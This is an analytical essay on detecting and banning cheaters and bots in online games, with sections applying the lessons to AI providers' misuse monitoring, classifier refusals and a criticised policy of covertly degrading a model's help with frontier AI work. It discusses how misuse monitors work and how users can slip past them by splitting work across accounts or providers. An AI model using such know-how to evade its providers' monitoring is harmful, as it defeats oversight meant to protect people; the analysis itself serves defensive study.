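More importantly, the bots in a set of old logs can't react to the detector. Researchers usually train it on a random nine-tenths of the data and test it on the rest. The bots in the test data come from the same months as those in the training data, and probably often from the same gold farms running the same program, so the test shows whether the detector can recognise more of what it has already seen. To learn how it would do against opponents who adapt, researchers would have to train it on one period, use it to ban bots, and then measure how many it found among those that came back.

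*A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles* (Chung, Park and colleagues, 2013) sorts players into groups with similar styles and trains a separate detector for each group, so that a keen fighter isn't compared with a keen collector. The idea is sensible, but it was tested in a game that sold its players an official bot as an in-game item, an extreme case in which nobody who used that bot had any reason to hide it.

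Lee and colleagues designed their system to adapt when bots change. It compares every player's estimated bot probability with the one from the period before. If the two sets of probabilities suddenly stop matching, bots have probably changed their behaviour, so the system retrains on fresh examples and alerts staff if the new version's AUC is below 0.9. This should detect when known bots begin to act differently. A new kind of bot that gets a low score from its first day would not show up in this comparison, so the operator would still need people to watch randomly chosen characters and supply new labels.

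### When most flags are wrong

Even a detector that keeps its accuracy can produce mostly false accusations if few users break the rules. Suppose a game has a million accounts, of which 1% are bots, and a detector catches 95% of the bots but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent players. If the operator bans every flagged account, it will ban 9,500 of the 10,000 bots and 9,900 of the 990,000 innocent players, so more than half of the bans will be wrong.

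If p is the share of users who break the rules, d the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent users it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Serious misuse of an AI model is probably much rarer than botting in a popular MMO. Nobody outside the providers knows the true rate, but if it were one account in 10,000, the same detector run on a million accounts would catch 95 of the 100 misusers and flag 9,999 innocent people.

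| In a million accounts | 1% are bots | 1 in 10,000 is a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Rule-breakers flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Innocent users flagged | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 0.9% |

Catching the last five misusers would hardly change the share of flags that are right, but reducing false positives would raise it a great deal. For about half the flags to be right in the second case, the detector would have to flag no more than one innocent user in 10,000, instead of one in 100.

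Published results can make a detector look more reliable than it would be in practice, because rule-breakers are often much more common in test data than in real life. The figures from Kang and colleagues imply that their program wrongly flagged roughly 0.6% of the humans. Bots made up 15% of the characters in that test, and 96% of the characters the program flagged were bots. If bots had made up 1%, only about 55% of the flagged characters would have been bots.

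A small test may also be unable to measure the false positive rate the operator needs to know. Lee and colleagues tested their detector for the game Lineage on 149 humans. Wrongly flagging one of them would be a rate of 0.7%, or about 3,800 of the game's 570,000 weekly users. Even a test with no mistakes could not have ruled out a rate that high.

An operator can require stronger evidence before it flags anyone. *Identifying MMORPG Bots* offers a cautious scheme, which flagged no innocent players in the paper's data, and a more aggressive one that catches more bots. An operator can also require a second, different kind of evidence. If the first detector in the example passed its 19,400 flagged accounts to an equally accurate second detector, and the two made their mistakes independently, about 9,000 bots and 99 innocent players would remain flagged.

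Real detectors rarely make independent mistakes. Park and colleagues found that play time per day was the most important feature in one of their models, which explains why such models confuse bots with "heavy users", people who play a great deal. Somebody who plays 14 hours a day is likely to fail both a play-time test and a repetition test for the same reason. A second check works better if it uses a different kind of information. Lee and colleagues suggest looking only at flagged players who share an internet address with known bots or have spent little money on the game. The address check is reasonable, but the spending check would reduce complaints from paying customers partly by leaving the mistakes to fall on players who spend less.

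When an account is flagged for a rare offence, the operator should usually investigate before banning it. Waiting to ban gives the operator time to collect more evidence.

### The burden of kernel-level anti-cheat

A cheat that lets a player see through walls may leave only faint traces in the server's logs, so operators of shooter games still look for evidence on the player's own machine. But every honest player also has to install the kernel-level anti-cheat software that does this.

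Dorner and Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, compared four anti-cheat products with rootkits, which are malware that hides deep inside a computer. They listed seven traits of rootkits, including evading inspection, starting with the operating system, sending out data and resisting removal, and gave each product a point for every trait it shared. They call any product with at least 4 points rootkit-like. FACEIT Anti-Cheat scored 5, Vanguard 4, BattlEye 3 and Easy Anti-Cheat 2.

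The individual findings are more useful than the total score, which is a crude measure. Flame, a rootkit that the security company Kaspersky found in the Middle East in 2012, also scored 5, but its makers did not ask permission to install it. The 4-point threshold is also fragile. Vanguard received no point for remote access, although Dorner and Klausner describe a feature that lets its maker, Riot Games, disable or uninstall it remotely.

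Some of those findings concern privacy. Kernel software can read every other program's memory, and players have to trust the company about what it collects. All four products obscure their code to keep cheat makers from studying it, which also makes it hard for independent researchers to check them. FACEIT's driver constantly gathers information about which drivers and programs are running. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* summarises a legal analysis by Greidanus, who argues that European privacy law generally requires informed consent when a game scans beyond its own process. Greidanus found that most privacy policies mention such scanning only vaguely, so it is doubtful that players who click "accept" have given informed consent.

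The security burden falls on people who never cheat. A flaw in a kernel driver can give an attacker control of the whole computer. FACEIT also requires players to turn off Hyper-V, a Windows feature for running virtual machines, and tells them to disable a Windows protection called memory integrity. Some of its other requirements, such as Secure Boot, make a computer safer. But a player who turns off memory integrity for one game is less protected in everything else they do on that computer.

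The operators reply that less privileged software can't reliably find cheats in the kernel. Even a scanner in the kernel can miss a cheat that loaded before it, so Vanguard starts when the computer does, and Valorant won't run without it. FACEIT says it can't guarantee fair play while Hyper-V is on. Riot also pays outsiders who report flaws in Vanguard. The remote switch would let Riot remove the driver quickly if somebody found a serious flaw, but it would also be very valuable to an attacker who got control of it.

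In controlled tests, games with kernel-level protection stopped attacks that simpler systems missed, but that doesn't settle whether the protection is worth the burden on players. *A Systematic Review* reproduces a set of ratings that are one researcher's judgement, not measurements. Kernel drivers and statistical checks on the server both get 3 out of 4 for resistance to tampering, but the server checks are far less invasive and suit fewer kinds of game. An operator can also counter cheats that let players see through walls by having the server withhold the positions of hidden opponents. This takes more computing power and careful design, but the burden falls on the operator instead of the player.

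### From single requests to patterns of use

Providers of hosted AI models have the equivalent of a game server's logs, and they can compare accounts by payment details, internet addresses and the wording of requests. But they have very little like the reports players make about each other, because the victim of a fraudulent message usually can't tell whether an AI model wrote it, let alone which one.

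The simplest detector of AI misuse is a safeguard classifier that examines a single exchange. It works when the content would be dangerous in anybody's hands, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, but works badly when the harm depends on who is asking and why, as when a romance scammer asks for translations.

Many requests together can reveal a scammer even when no single request is suspicious. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, and scammers make a certain kind of request twice as often as honest users. One such request raises the chance that the account belongs to a scammer to about 2 in 10,000. If each further request were independent evidence of the same strength, ten requests in total would raise the chance to about 9%, and twenty to about 99%.

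Studies of cheating show the same effect. *A Systematic Review* describes a detector for the racing game Mario Kart Wii with an F1 score of 0.77 on single frames of play and 0.91 when it combined the frames of a whole race. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Another detector, for bots in the shooter Quake, needed more than 200 seconds of a character's movement before its accuracy passed 95%.

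The requests from one account are not independent, so a single innocent reason can explain many suspicious ones. A professional translator might submit hundreds of affectionate messages for work, just as a heavy user of a game might kill the same monster all day. To tell the translator from a romance scammer, the provider needs other details, such as whether the same declaration of love goes out to forty people under different names.

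Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, was an early system for finding such patterns across conversations. An AI model wrote a short summary of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system converted the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries got similar numbers, and grouped them into clusters. A model described each cluster, and Anthropic's staff could look through the descriptions without reading the conversations. In one case Clio found a network of accounts that used similarly built prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts together did, and Anthropic removed them.

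Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its ordinary classifiers, which had flagged job seekers asking for advice on their own CVs and people discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. A reviewer who sees these cases one at a time may dismiss each as an oddity, but a cluster of them points to a fault in the classifier.

Clustering works best when many people do similar things, and Clio's privacy rules discarded clusters that were too small, so a single dangerous user with an unusual project could go unnoticed. In February 2025 Anthropic described a complementary method, hierarchical summarisation, which it had developed for models that operate a computer on the user's behalf. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a human reviewer can see what a long series of actions adds up to. Anthropic's example was a click farm, a business that generates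 fake clicks on advertisements. Each click looks normal on its own, and the fraud is visible only when thousands from the same source are viewed together. Anthropic's March 2025 misuse report described using both methods together with classifiers.

These systems face the same limits as the detectors in games. A user who spreads a project over several accounts leaves less of a pattern in each, and a reseller who sends many customers' requests through one account makes them look like one person. If a user divides the work between two companies' models, neither company has the whole pattern unless they share information. The provider also has to keep conversations long enough to compare them, which gives it a large store of private material to protect. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps nothing, so it can't search their past conversations for patterns.

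## When to ban

An operator that has detected a cheater still has to choose when to act. It can ban the account immediately. It can keep a list of detected accounts and close them all on one day, weeks or months later, in a ban wave. Or it can use covert restriction, which leaves the account open but quietly limits it, for example by matching suspects only with one another or by hiding opponents from them.

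### Why operators wait

Cheat sellers usually don't know how an operator detected their product, and immediate bans help them find out. If only customers with the newest version lose their accounts, the seller can look at what changed in that version. If the operator waits a month, it bans users of several versions at once, and the seller has many more possible causes to check.

Blizzard gave a similar reason in a forum post about its shooter Overwatch, then five years old. It said it preferred not to announce its fixes so that it could catch people still using the cheat. Its large ban waves typically hit tens of thousands of accounts, and the one it announced that day hit more than 10,000. Between waves, it banned about a thousand accounts a week.

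A ban wave doesn't always involve deliberate delay. Blizzard explained that the most sophisticated cheats take longer to analyse. Once the company can detect one, it can ban everybody who has been using it, and to outsiders this looks the same as if it had identified those players months earlier and waited.

Ban waves may also hurt the seller's reputation. An anonymous employee of a game company told Vice that sellers advertise their cheats as undetected and blame customers who lose their accounts for playing too obviously. That excuse is much less convincing if all the customers lose their accounts on the same day. After a World of Warcraft ban wave against the bot Honorbuddy, its maker, Bossland, conceded that as far as it knew every bot for the game had been "fully hit", according to TechSpot.

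The biggest ban waves remove tens of thousands of accounts. Vice lists waves of between 15,000 and 70,000 accounts in Call of Duty: Warzone, a free shooter from Activision. In March 2022 Activision removed 90,000 Call of Duty accounts in a week (Gameranx, 2022). Blizzard closed or suspended more than 74,000 World of Warcraft accounts in a month in 2020, some of them in a wave, according to its *Actions Taken to Address Exploitative Gameplay*. These totals don't show how many cheaters were left.

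### A model of the choice

Suppose a cheat gains 100 users a day, and the operator has just found a signal that identifies all of them. We can count the harm in cheater-days, where one cheater-day is one person cheating for one day.

If the operator bans at once, it catches 100 new users on each of the first two days. The seller notices and releases a repaired version. If the operator then needs 28 days to find a new signal, the number of active cheaters grows steadily from 0 to 2,800. The average is 1,400, so the harm is 28 × 1,400, or about 39,000 cheater-days. If the operator instead waits until day 30 to ban anyone, the number grows to 3,000 and the harm is 30 × 1,500, or 45,000 cheater-days, but it then bans all 3,000.

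By day 30 the wave has caught 2,800 more people but allowed about 5,800 more cheater-days, roughly two for each extra ban. That may be worthwhile in a game where one cheater spoils a few matches a day.

The answer changes if the operator can find a new signal in two days. The cheat then works for only two days out of every four. Each two-day gap in detection produces 200 cheater-days, or about 1,500 a month, and the operator still catches nearly everyone. A ban wave would allow thirty times as much cheating and catch almost no additional cheaters.

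| Policy | Users banned by day 30 | Cheater-days |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at once; new signal takes 28 days | 200 | about 39,000 |
| Ban at once; new signal takes 2 days | about 3,000 | about 1,500 |
| Wave on day 30 | 3,000 | 45,000 |

Delaying bans is therefore worthwhile only when signals are slow to replace and each day of abuse does little harm. Even then, the table overstates the wave's advantage because it stops counting on day 30. If the operator finds its new signal that day, and the signal also identifies people already using the repaired cheat, the operator can ban the other 2,800 too. It will then have caught as many people as it would have with a wave, while allowing less cheating.

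So the case for waiting must depend on factors the table leaves out. The search for a new signal might take 90 days, or fail. An operator that waits can use the time to look for a second signal while the cheat's maker has no reason to change it. Mass bans might also scare off customers, whereas in the model 100 people a day keep buying the cheat regardless of what happens to earlier buyers.

The model also assumes that the signal will still work on day 30, but the seller might destroy it by accident in a routine update. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, include this risk in a model of a different problem: when a government should use a secret way into another country's computers. They define stealth, S, as the chance that the method will still work next year if the government uses it now, and persistence, P, as the chance that it will still work if the government doesn't.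 The government waits until the stakes reach some threshold. The value of the method is then

V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S)),

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today.

In one example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and using the method halves its chance of surviving. If P is only 0.1, the government should use the method on any roll, because the method will probably be useless next year anyway. If P is 1, it should wait for a 4 or higher. Waiting is better when use is likely to reveal the method, when the method is likely to keep working if unused, and when the stakes are occasionally very high. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that if the stakes never change, the owner should use the method immediately and for as long as possible.

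An operator that waits loses fewer bans than we would expect from the model, because many of the cheaters it ignores today will still be there to ban next month. A government that lets an opportunity pass may never get it back. Ban waves may therefore make sense even against a steady flow of cheaters, where the stakes look constant and the model would seem to rule waves out. But the operator can't get back the matches that those cheaters spoil in the meantime.

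### Who pays for the delay

Honest players suffer most of the harm from delayed bans. Replying to Blizzard's 2020 announcement, one player asked why anyone whose bot made a profit in the weeks or months between ban waves would stop making new accounts. Blizzard had already answered part of this complaint, writing that it also removes bots at night and on weekends, and that much of the delay comes from having to prove that nobody is at the keyboard.

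Operators can repair some of the damage. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (March 2025) announced that Call of Duty would refund ranking points to players who had recently lost ranked matches to a cheater Activision later banned. At first the refunds covered only the previous two weeks, so if Activision waited a month to ban a cheater, the early victims would get no refund.

Delaying bans also gives players a reason to doubt the operator's motives, because the operator collects monthly fees from bots on subscription accounts. In 2015 Blizzard banned a large number of World of Warcraft players soon after publishing its subscriber numbers, and SiliconANGLE reported that some players suspected it of waiting until the numbers were out. Their only evidence was the timing, but an operator that keeps its reasons for delay secret can't easily disprove such a suspicion.

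Delayed bans are harder for wrongly banned players to dispute. A player who loses an account an hour after installing a new program can at least suspect the program, but one banned six weeks later has little idea what to contest. Insider Gaming reports that somebody exploited a flaw in Call of Duty's anti-cheat system to get innocent players banned. One popular streamer endured weeks of accusations and abuse before Activision restored the account. Reversing such bans is also difficult, because real cheaters caught by the same check may get their accounts back too.

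Fenwick's *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave of Games* (2026), a note from an American law firm, accepts that game companies often need to conceal how they detect cheats, but warns that players who can't see the reasons for a ban are more likely to think it arbitrary. It suggests that companies consider how they handle appeals and whether a person meaningfully reviews each decision. An operator can offer appeals and human review without publishing its detection signals, because a reviewer who knows the evidence can correct a mistake without showing that evidence to the player.

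Sellers and bot farms also learn to expect ban waves. If an account earns back its cost in two weeks, a farm can treat a wave every few months as a regular expense and sell its stock of coins before the next one is due. Irregular timing makes planning harder, but it doesn't help if the account has already earned back its cost.

### Do waves deter anyone?

The best evidence for delaying bans and issuing them in waves comes from the difficulties of cheat sellers. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (May 2025) describes a cheat provider that returned after weeks offline. Activision detected the new version and banned its customers in a large wave, and the provider went offline again. This supports the idea that losing many customers at once can close a seller down. But Activision acted soon after the provider's return, so speed may have mattered more than delay. Activision was also sending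 legal demands to other companies in the cheating business, so it is hard to know how much the bans contributed to the many closures it has announced.

Other sellers carried on. When a ban wave hit about 20,000 Warzone accounts, an administrator of the cheat site EngineOwning said its developers would continue to "work on the detection", according to PC Gamer's *20,000 Call of Duty*. *Anti-Cheat*, by Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, estimates that 80 websites selling cheats have a combined revenue of between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year. The market might be much bigger without bans, but bans have clearly not ended it.

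In 2020 Blizzard called bans "a cost of doing business" for professional bot farms. A developer quoted by Wowhead said that players may see more bots after a ban wave, because the farms start again with new characters and send them through the same areas together. The wave may still have worked, since a farm that keeps starting again earns less, so comparing the number of visible bots before and after a wave could easily be misleading.

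Some of the most useful figures come from an open warning, which is nearly the opposite of a ban wave. In 2023 Activision announced that it could detect certain devices that give players an unfair advantage. Its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) found that use of the devices fell by 59% within two weeks, and that 57% of "those users" did not use the device again while 43% tried to get around the rule. Some of the apparent quitters may have found a way to avoid detection. Activision admits that cheat makers began working on this as soon as it announced the check. Even so, the warning seems to have changed many people's behaviour without a month of tolerated cheating.

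None of this evidence compares similar groups of players under ban waves and under immediate bans, so nobody can separate the effect of a wave from that of a new detector, a lawsuit or a quiet month. EA (2024) uses both waves and individual bans in its shooter Apex Legends. It had banned more than 6 million accounts in five years and was still banning over 100,000 a month, but admitted it had not been as successful as it needed to be.

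Activision has moved towards faster bans. In 2022 it banned cheaters daily but "often in large waves", according to its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Progress Report* (2022). Before the launch of Call of Duty: Black Ops 6 in October 2024, it set a goal of removing cheaters within an hour of their first match, as Biazzi reported in *Activision wants to ban cheaters in Black Ops 6 "within one hour"*. Its anti-cheat system then performed poorly at the start of the game's first season, and its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (December 2024) promised hourly bans. By the following spring it was banning new cheating accounts within four matches on average. Under the model, faster bans are the better choice for an operator that can replace its signals quickly. Waves are still in use, though, and Rocket League (2026) announced that its waves against bots had become more frequent.

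### Keeping cheaters in the game

Covert restriction is meant to protect honest players while the company keeps learning from watching the cheater. Activision calls its versions "mitigations". Damage Shield makes a cheater's shots do very little harm, Cloaking makes honest players invisible and silent to the cheater, and Disarm takes away the cheater's weapons. Activision studies the account and the machine while the restriction is in force, then bans the player.

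These restrictions are often easy to notice. A cheater whose gun vanishes knows that something is wrong, and Activision notes that many go on social media to ask what happened. They learn roughly as much as they would from a ban. A restriction that looks like bad luck or a poor connection stays secret for longer, but an innocent player restricted by mistake would also struggle to recognise it and complain.

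Decoys avoid much of this problem. Activision can place a false character, which it calls a hallucination, where only a suspect's cheating software can detect it. An honest player never sees the character, so a suspect who aims at it reveals that they are cheating. Durst and Taylor (2023), in *Reversing Anti-Cheat's Detection-Generation Cycle With Configurable Hallucinations*, argue that this reverses the usual contest. Cheat makers now have to work out which characters are false, and the operator can keep changing how they behave.

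Separate matchmaking affects more innocent people. Activision puts suspicious accounts into "Limited Matchmaking" while its staff investigate. Players had long complained about these "shadowban" lobbies, but PCGamesN's *228,000 Call of Duty cheaters have been banned* describes Activision's March 2025 update as its first proper acknowledgement of them. Activision stressed that the players in them were suspects rather than confirmed cheaters, and made up less than 0.15% of all players.

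That figure excludes friends who are put in the restricted pool because they joined a suspect's party. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (September 2025) reported that more than 75% of the players in the pool had arrived this way, so there were at least three companions for every suspect. Activision began notifying both suspects and companions. The notice warns real cheaters, but that seems acceptable because it tells so many other people why their matches have changed. The same update reported that mitigations had disrupted more than 55,000 cheaters in August, although Activision now banned most cheaters as soon as it detected them.

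Separate matchmaking can be done openly. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (June 2026) announced a separate pool for PCs that fail a security check and explained how players could get out of it.

### Refusals and hidden limits in AI

An attacker refused by an AI model knows at once that the request failed and can try different wording seconds later. A ban warns a cheat seller much more slowly. But the refusal also withholds the answer, while a cheater listed for next month's ban wave keeps cheating until then. The argument for letting abuse continue is therefore much weaker in AI.

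Providers can also sometimes replace a failed signal quickly. After Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block that method. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that it also charges for some refused requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Innocent users pay for those refusals too, although the company charges only for refusals by the classifiers that make the fewest mistakes.

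Some providers have nevertheless restricted users covertly. In February 2026, OpenAI was moving users it suspected of dangerous cybersecurity work from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model. A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, contains the company's statement that it planned to add notifications, which implies that users weren't yet getting them. By the end of April, the product showed a notice and the logs recorded the substituted model, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan also found that repeated flags could reroute every request from an account, and that ordinary programming work often set off the classifier.

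OpenAI now shows users a message when a request needs extra safety checks, and tells them that the message doesn't mean they have broken a rule. It promises not to switch models silently "through this control", but that promise covers only one of its safeguards.

Anthropic went further with Fable 5. Its system card, a long document on the model's safety, disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened help with frontier AI development, such as designing the systems used to train large models. Users would see no notice and still appear to be using the same model. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the methods, which included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

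Researchers objected within hours. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for the same research while weakening it for others, a complaint that would also apply to a disclosed restriction.

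Anthropic's reasons for using an invisible safeguard resembled Blizzard's for keeping quiet about fixes. It said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be more robust. It said it could release an invisible one sooner and aim it more narrowly, with very few false positives. But the company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, as Willison (2026) records in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now describes a visible switch to a weaker Opus model instead.

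The critics were right about the secrecy. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another tool, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may abandon a good idea or build on a bad design. Users can't report mistakes they don't know about, so a lack of complaints would have been weak evidence that Anthropic rarely weakened answers to innocent requests. Activision says it uses mitigations on accounts it has verified as cheating, whereas Anthropic was relying on a classifier's judgement of a request. Anthropic disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but that did not help users work out whether a particular answer was affected.

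Distillation is a harder case, because the person copying a model wants large numbers of good answers. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) mentions real-time defences that can make the copy worse, but doesn't explain whether the customer would notice. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answers most useful to customers can also be the most useful for copying the model. A provider that weakens those answers therefore risks making them worse for honest customers too.

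Deliberately delayed bans are harder to document. Google describes a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week to develop its attacks. Google disabled the group's accounts and used what it had learned to improve its classifiers and its model. But it doesn't claim to have left the accounts open in order to learn from them, and it may have recognised the pattern only later.

### Harms that can't wait

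The same report describes a group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. The campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. If a provider recognised such a search but waited until next month's ban wave to ban the group's account, it would leave the targets exposed to phishing in order to keep its detection method hidden.

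Delaying a ban is indefensible when continued access could help someone build a weapon capable of mass killing, break into a computer system, sexually exploit a child or defraud someone. These harms fall on people outside the service, and the provider can't undo them the way a game company can restore ranking points lost to cheaters. Delay is easier to justify when a user is writing spam for search engines or opening accounts in bulk, provided that it helps the provider find the rest of the network.

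A provider can refuse a dangerous request immediately and still leave the account open for a few days while it looks for linked accounts. This is safe only if its safeguards reliably stop any other dangerous requests the account sends in the meantime. If somebody has already found a way past them, the provider should close the account, even though it will learn less.

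## What it costs to break the rules

A banned rule-breaker loses their account. For someone who breaks the rules to make money, that is a business expense, and an operator can try to raise it until the business is no longer profitable. This is economic deterrence. Prevention, by contrast, makes an attack impossible. For example, a server that checks every character's speed prevents teleporting, however much a cheater is willing to spend. Deterrence leaves the attack possible, so it works only on people who care whether they lose money.

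The operator tries to raise attacker cost, which is the money, time and risk a rule-breaker must spend for each success. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) applies a simple version of this reasoning to people who take on a share of a large computation and may return made-up answers. A rational participant cheats only if the expected return is at least as high as the return from doing the work honestly. The supervisor can therefore deter cheating by raising the chance of catching it, raising the penalty, or making honest work pay better. A game company has much less influence over the third option, because a gold farmer's honest alternative is usually another job.

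*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) calculates when an attacker should not attack at all. If a successful break-in is worth G and each unit of effort costs c, a rational attacker will never spend more than G/c units. If each unit's chance of success is below about c/G, even that maximum effort would bring less than one success on average, so attacking isn't worthwhile. For example, if a break-in is worth ten units of effort, a rational attacker won't attack when each unit has less than about a 10% chance of success. The paper calls the defence spending needed to make the chance that low the "Price of Deterrence".

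### The profit from one account

A gold farm's decision is simpler, because it earns a little every day until the operator closes the account. Its profit from one account is

profit = (net daily income × days until the ban) − cost of the account.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new account costs a gold farm $20 and earns $2 a day after wages and other running costs. The farm breaks even on day ten. If accounts last 30 days, each makes a $40 profit, but if the game operator cuts that to 15 days, the profit falls to $10.

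| Days until the ban | Profit per account | Profit over 30 days, replacing each banned account |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $40 | $40 |
| 15 | $10 | $20 |
| 10 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | −$10 | −$60 |

Halving an account's life cuts the profit per account by three-quarters, but it cuts the farm's monthly profit only by half because the farm opens a second account. If accounts last less than ten days, each new one adds to the farm's loss.

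The operator can also ban accounts before they earn anything. EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report* (2026) describes programs that create hundreds or thousands of accounts in a very short time, most of which CCP, the game's operator, closes before anyone logs in. The farm then loses whatever it paid for the account, which may be close to nothing. According to RuneScape's *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, the vast majority of gold farming took place in the free version of the game, where farmers could use disposable accounts. A free account can make money even if it is banned after one day.

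A bot can also earn back the price of a paid account quickly. Mein-MMO's *WoW* describes an exploit that let a World of Warcraft bot collect about 1.2 million gold a day and recover that price in under 24 hours. If the bot ran for three weeks before the next ban wave, it would make a profit on about 20 of those 21 days.

### What a real farm earned

Heeks reproduces monthly accounts from 2005 or 2006 for a Beijing gold farm with ten workers and a manager. The workers produced 60,000 World of Warcraft gold a month, which sold for $17 per 100, or $10,200. Costs were $2,790, about half of it wages, leaving a profit of $7,410. The farm had ten game subscriptions, so it made nearly $25 per account per day, more than ten times the figure in the invented example. At that rate, a $20 account would have paid for itself around the end of its first shift.

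The true profit was lower, because these figures leave out the cost of computers and software, and the farm shared its profit with contacts abroad. Even so, this farm would have stayed profitable unless bans came within a day or two.

One of Blizzard's countermeasures does appear in the accounts as a regular cost. Blizzard blocked Chinese internet addresses from its American servers, so the farm paid $300 a month for an American connection, twice what it paid in subscriptions. The connection made up about a tenth of the farm's costs and hardly affected its profit.

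Competition did far more damage. The farm needed about $4.70 per 100 gold to cover its costs, but the price fell below that in 2007, when another Chinese farm was getting $3. If the Beijing farm had sold at $3 and doubled its output without spending more, it would have made $810 a month, or $2.70 per account per day. A $20 account would have taken more than a week to pay for itself, so a ban in the first week would have caused a loss. Bans are a much stronger deterrent once competition has reduced a farm's margin.

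Doubling output is a cautious assumption. Heeks notes that workers had earned 200 to 300 gold in a 12-hour shift, while guides from 2008 promised 100 gold an hour, or 1,200 over the same shift. Farms also kept more of the price by selling directly to players, since brokers had typically taken about half.

Losing an account can cost a farm much more than the price of a new one, because the farm also loses the hours spent raising the character and any unsold coins. One Chinese manager reported losing thousands of dollars' worth of stock in each of five shutdowns. A farm can limit the loss of coins by selling them quickly. Heeks suspected that most bans were a nuisance and an accepted cost, and the reports from Beijing support that view, at least for the years when prices were high.

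### Bans raise the price of gold

The formula treats daily income as fixed, but bans can raise it. If an operator closes enough farms, less gold reaches the market and the price rises, so the surviving farms earn more for the same work.

The best-documented case comes from EVE Online, whose currency is called ISK. Nosy Gamer (2018), a blog that follows the game's black market, found that the price of a billion ISK on a trading site rose 38.9%, from $4.32 to $6.00, between the day after that year's Fanfest, the game's convention, and 15 July. CCP, the game's developer, had announced 8,771 bans for real-money trading and 4,250 for botting since February. The blogger thought the bans played a large role but named other possible causes, including a war inside the game that kept sellers from restocking, and Russia's attempt to block the Telegram messaging service, which disrupted connections to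 CCP's servers.

In May 2017 the same blog found 13 buyers on one site who had lost accounts after dealing with four sellers, and it took the rising price of ISK as evidence that the ban wave went further (Nosy Gamer, 2017). Engadget's *Blizzard's gold farmer bans sends world economy into tailspin* (2008) reported that people who tracked the black market saw the price of World of Warcraft gold double within a couple of weeks in the summer of 2008. It attributed the rise to Blizzard's bans but offered little evidence.

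A price rise like the one in EVE could undo much of the effect of faster bans. Suppose the invented account brings in $5 a day and costs $3 a day to run, which leaves the same $2. If the price of gold rises by 38.9%, the account brings in $6.95 a day and leaves $3.95. An account that lasts only 15 days now makes about $39, almost as much as a 30-day account made at the old price. A farm that survives the crackdown can run two such accounts in a month and nearly double its monthly profit.

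That profit should attract new farms, which will push the price down again. In a market that anyone can enter, the price should settle where it just covers costs. If an account lasts 30 days, the farm needs $3.67 a day to cover running costs and that day's share of the $20. If it lasts 15 days, the farm needs $4.33, or 18% more. In the long run buyers pay for the bans, and the bans reduce gold farming only to the extent that buyers refuse to pay the extra 18%. Buyers have another reason to refuse when the operator sells currency legally.

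Heeks's figures suggest that bans don't raise prices for long. Across leading games, in-game currencies lost about 75% of their value against the dollar between June 2005 and June 2008, while operators were banning farmers and suing them. Heeks took this as a sign that bans had not greatly reduced supply. Cheaper production could also explain much of the fall, and without the bans prices might have fallen further. But any scarcity the bans caused was too small or too brief to prevent the fall.

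Honest players may also fill the gap that banned farms leave. *Unholy Rage* reported that after CCP's 2009 mass ban in EVE Online, regular players were moving into mining because bots no longer stripped the asteroid belts. This is a gain even if the black-market price later recovers. RuneScape's operator, Jagex, banned more than 6.2 million bot accounts in 2026, and Notebookcheck reports that the prices of heavily botted items stabilised.

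A crackdown could also favour large sellers, who can survive losing more accounts. In their study of trading communities, Lee and colleagues followed one game for a year and found that a few groups came to control the black market. They did not test whether bans caused this, and economies of scale might also have caused it.

### The price of a cheat

Cheat shops publish their prices, so an attacker's costs are easier to observe in cheating than in gold farming. Collins and colleagues used those prices to test whether stronger defences make cheating more expensive.

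Researchers studied 80 shops, mostly hosted in Europe and North America, that sell cheats by subscription for $10 to $240 a month. The shops don't publish their sales, so the researchers estimated customer numbers from each shop's monthly visits, assuming that 0.7% to 4% of visitors buy something, as in an ordinary online shop. They then multiplied the number of customers by the shop's average price to estimate revenue. Together, the shops had an estimated 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and annual revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million.

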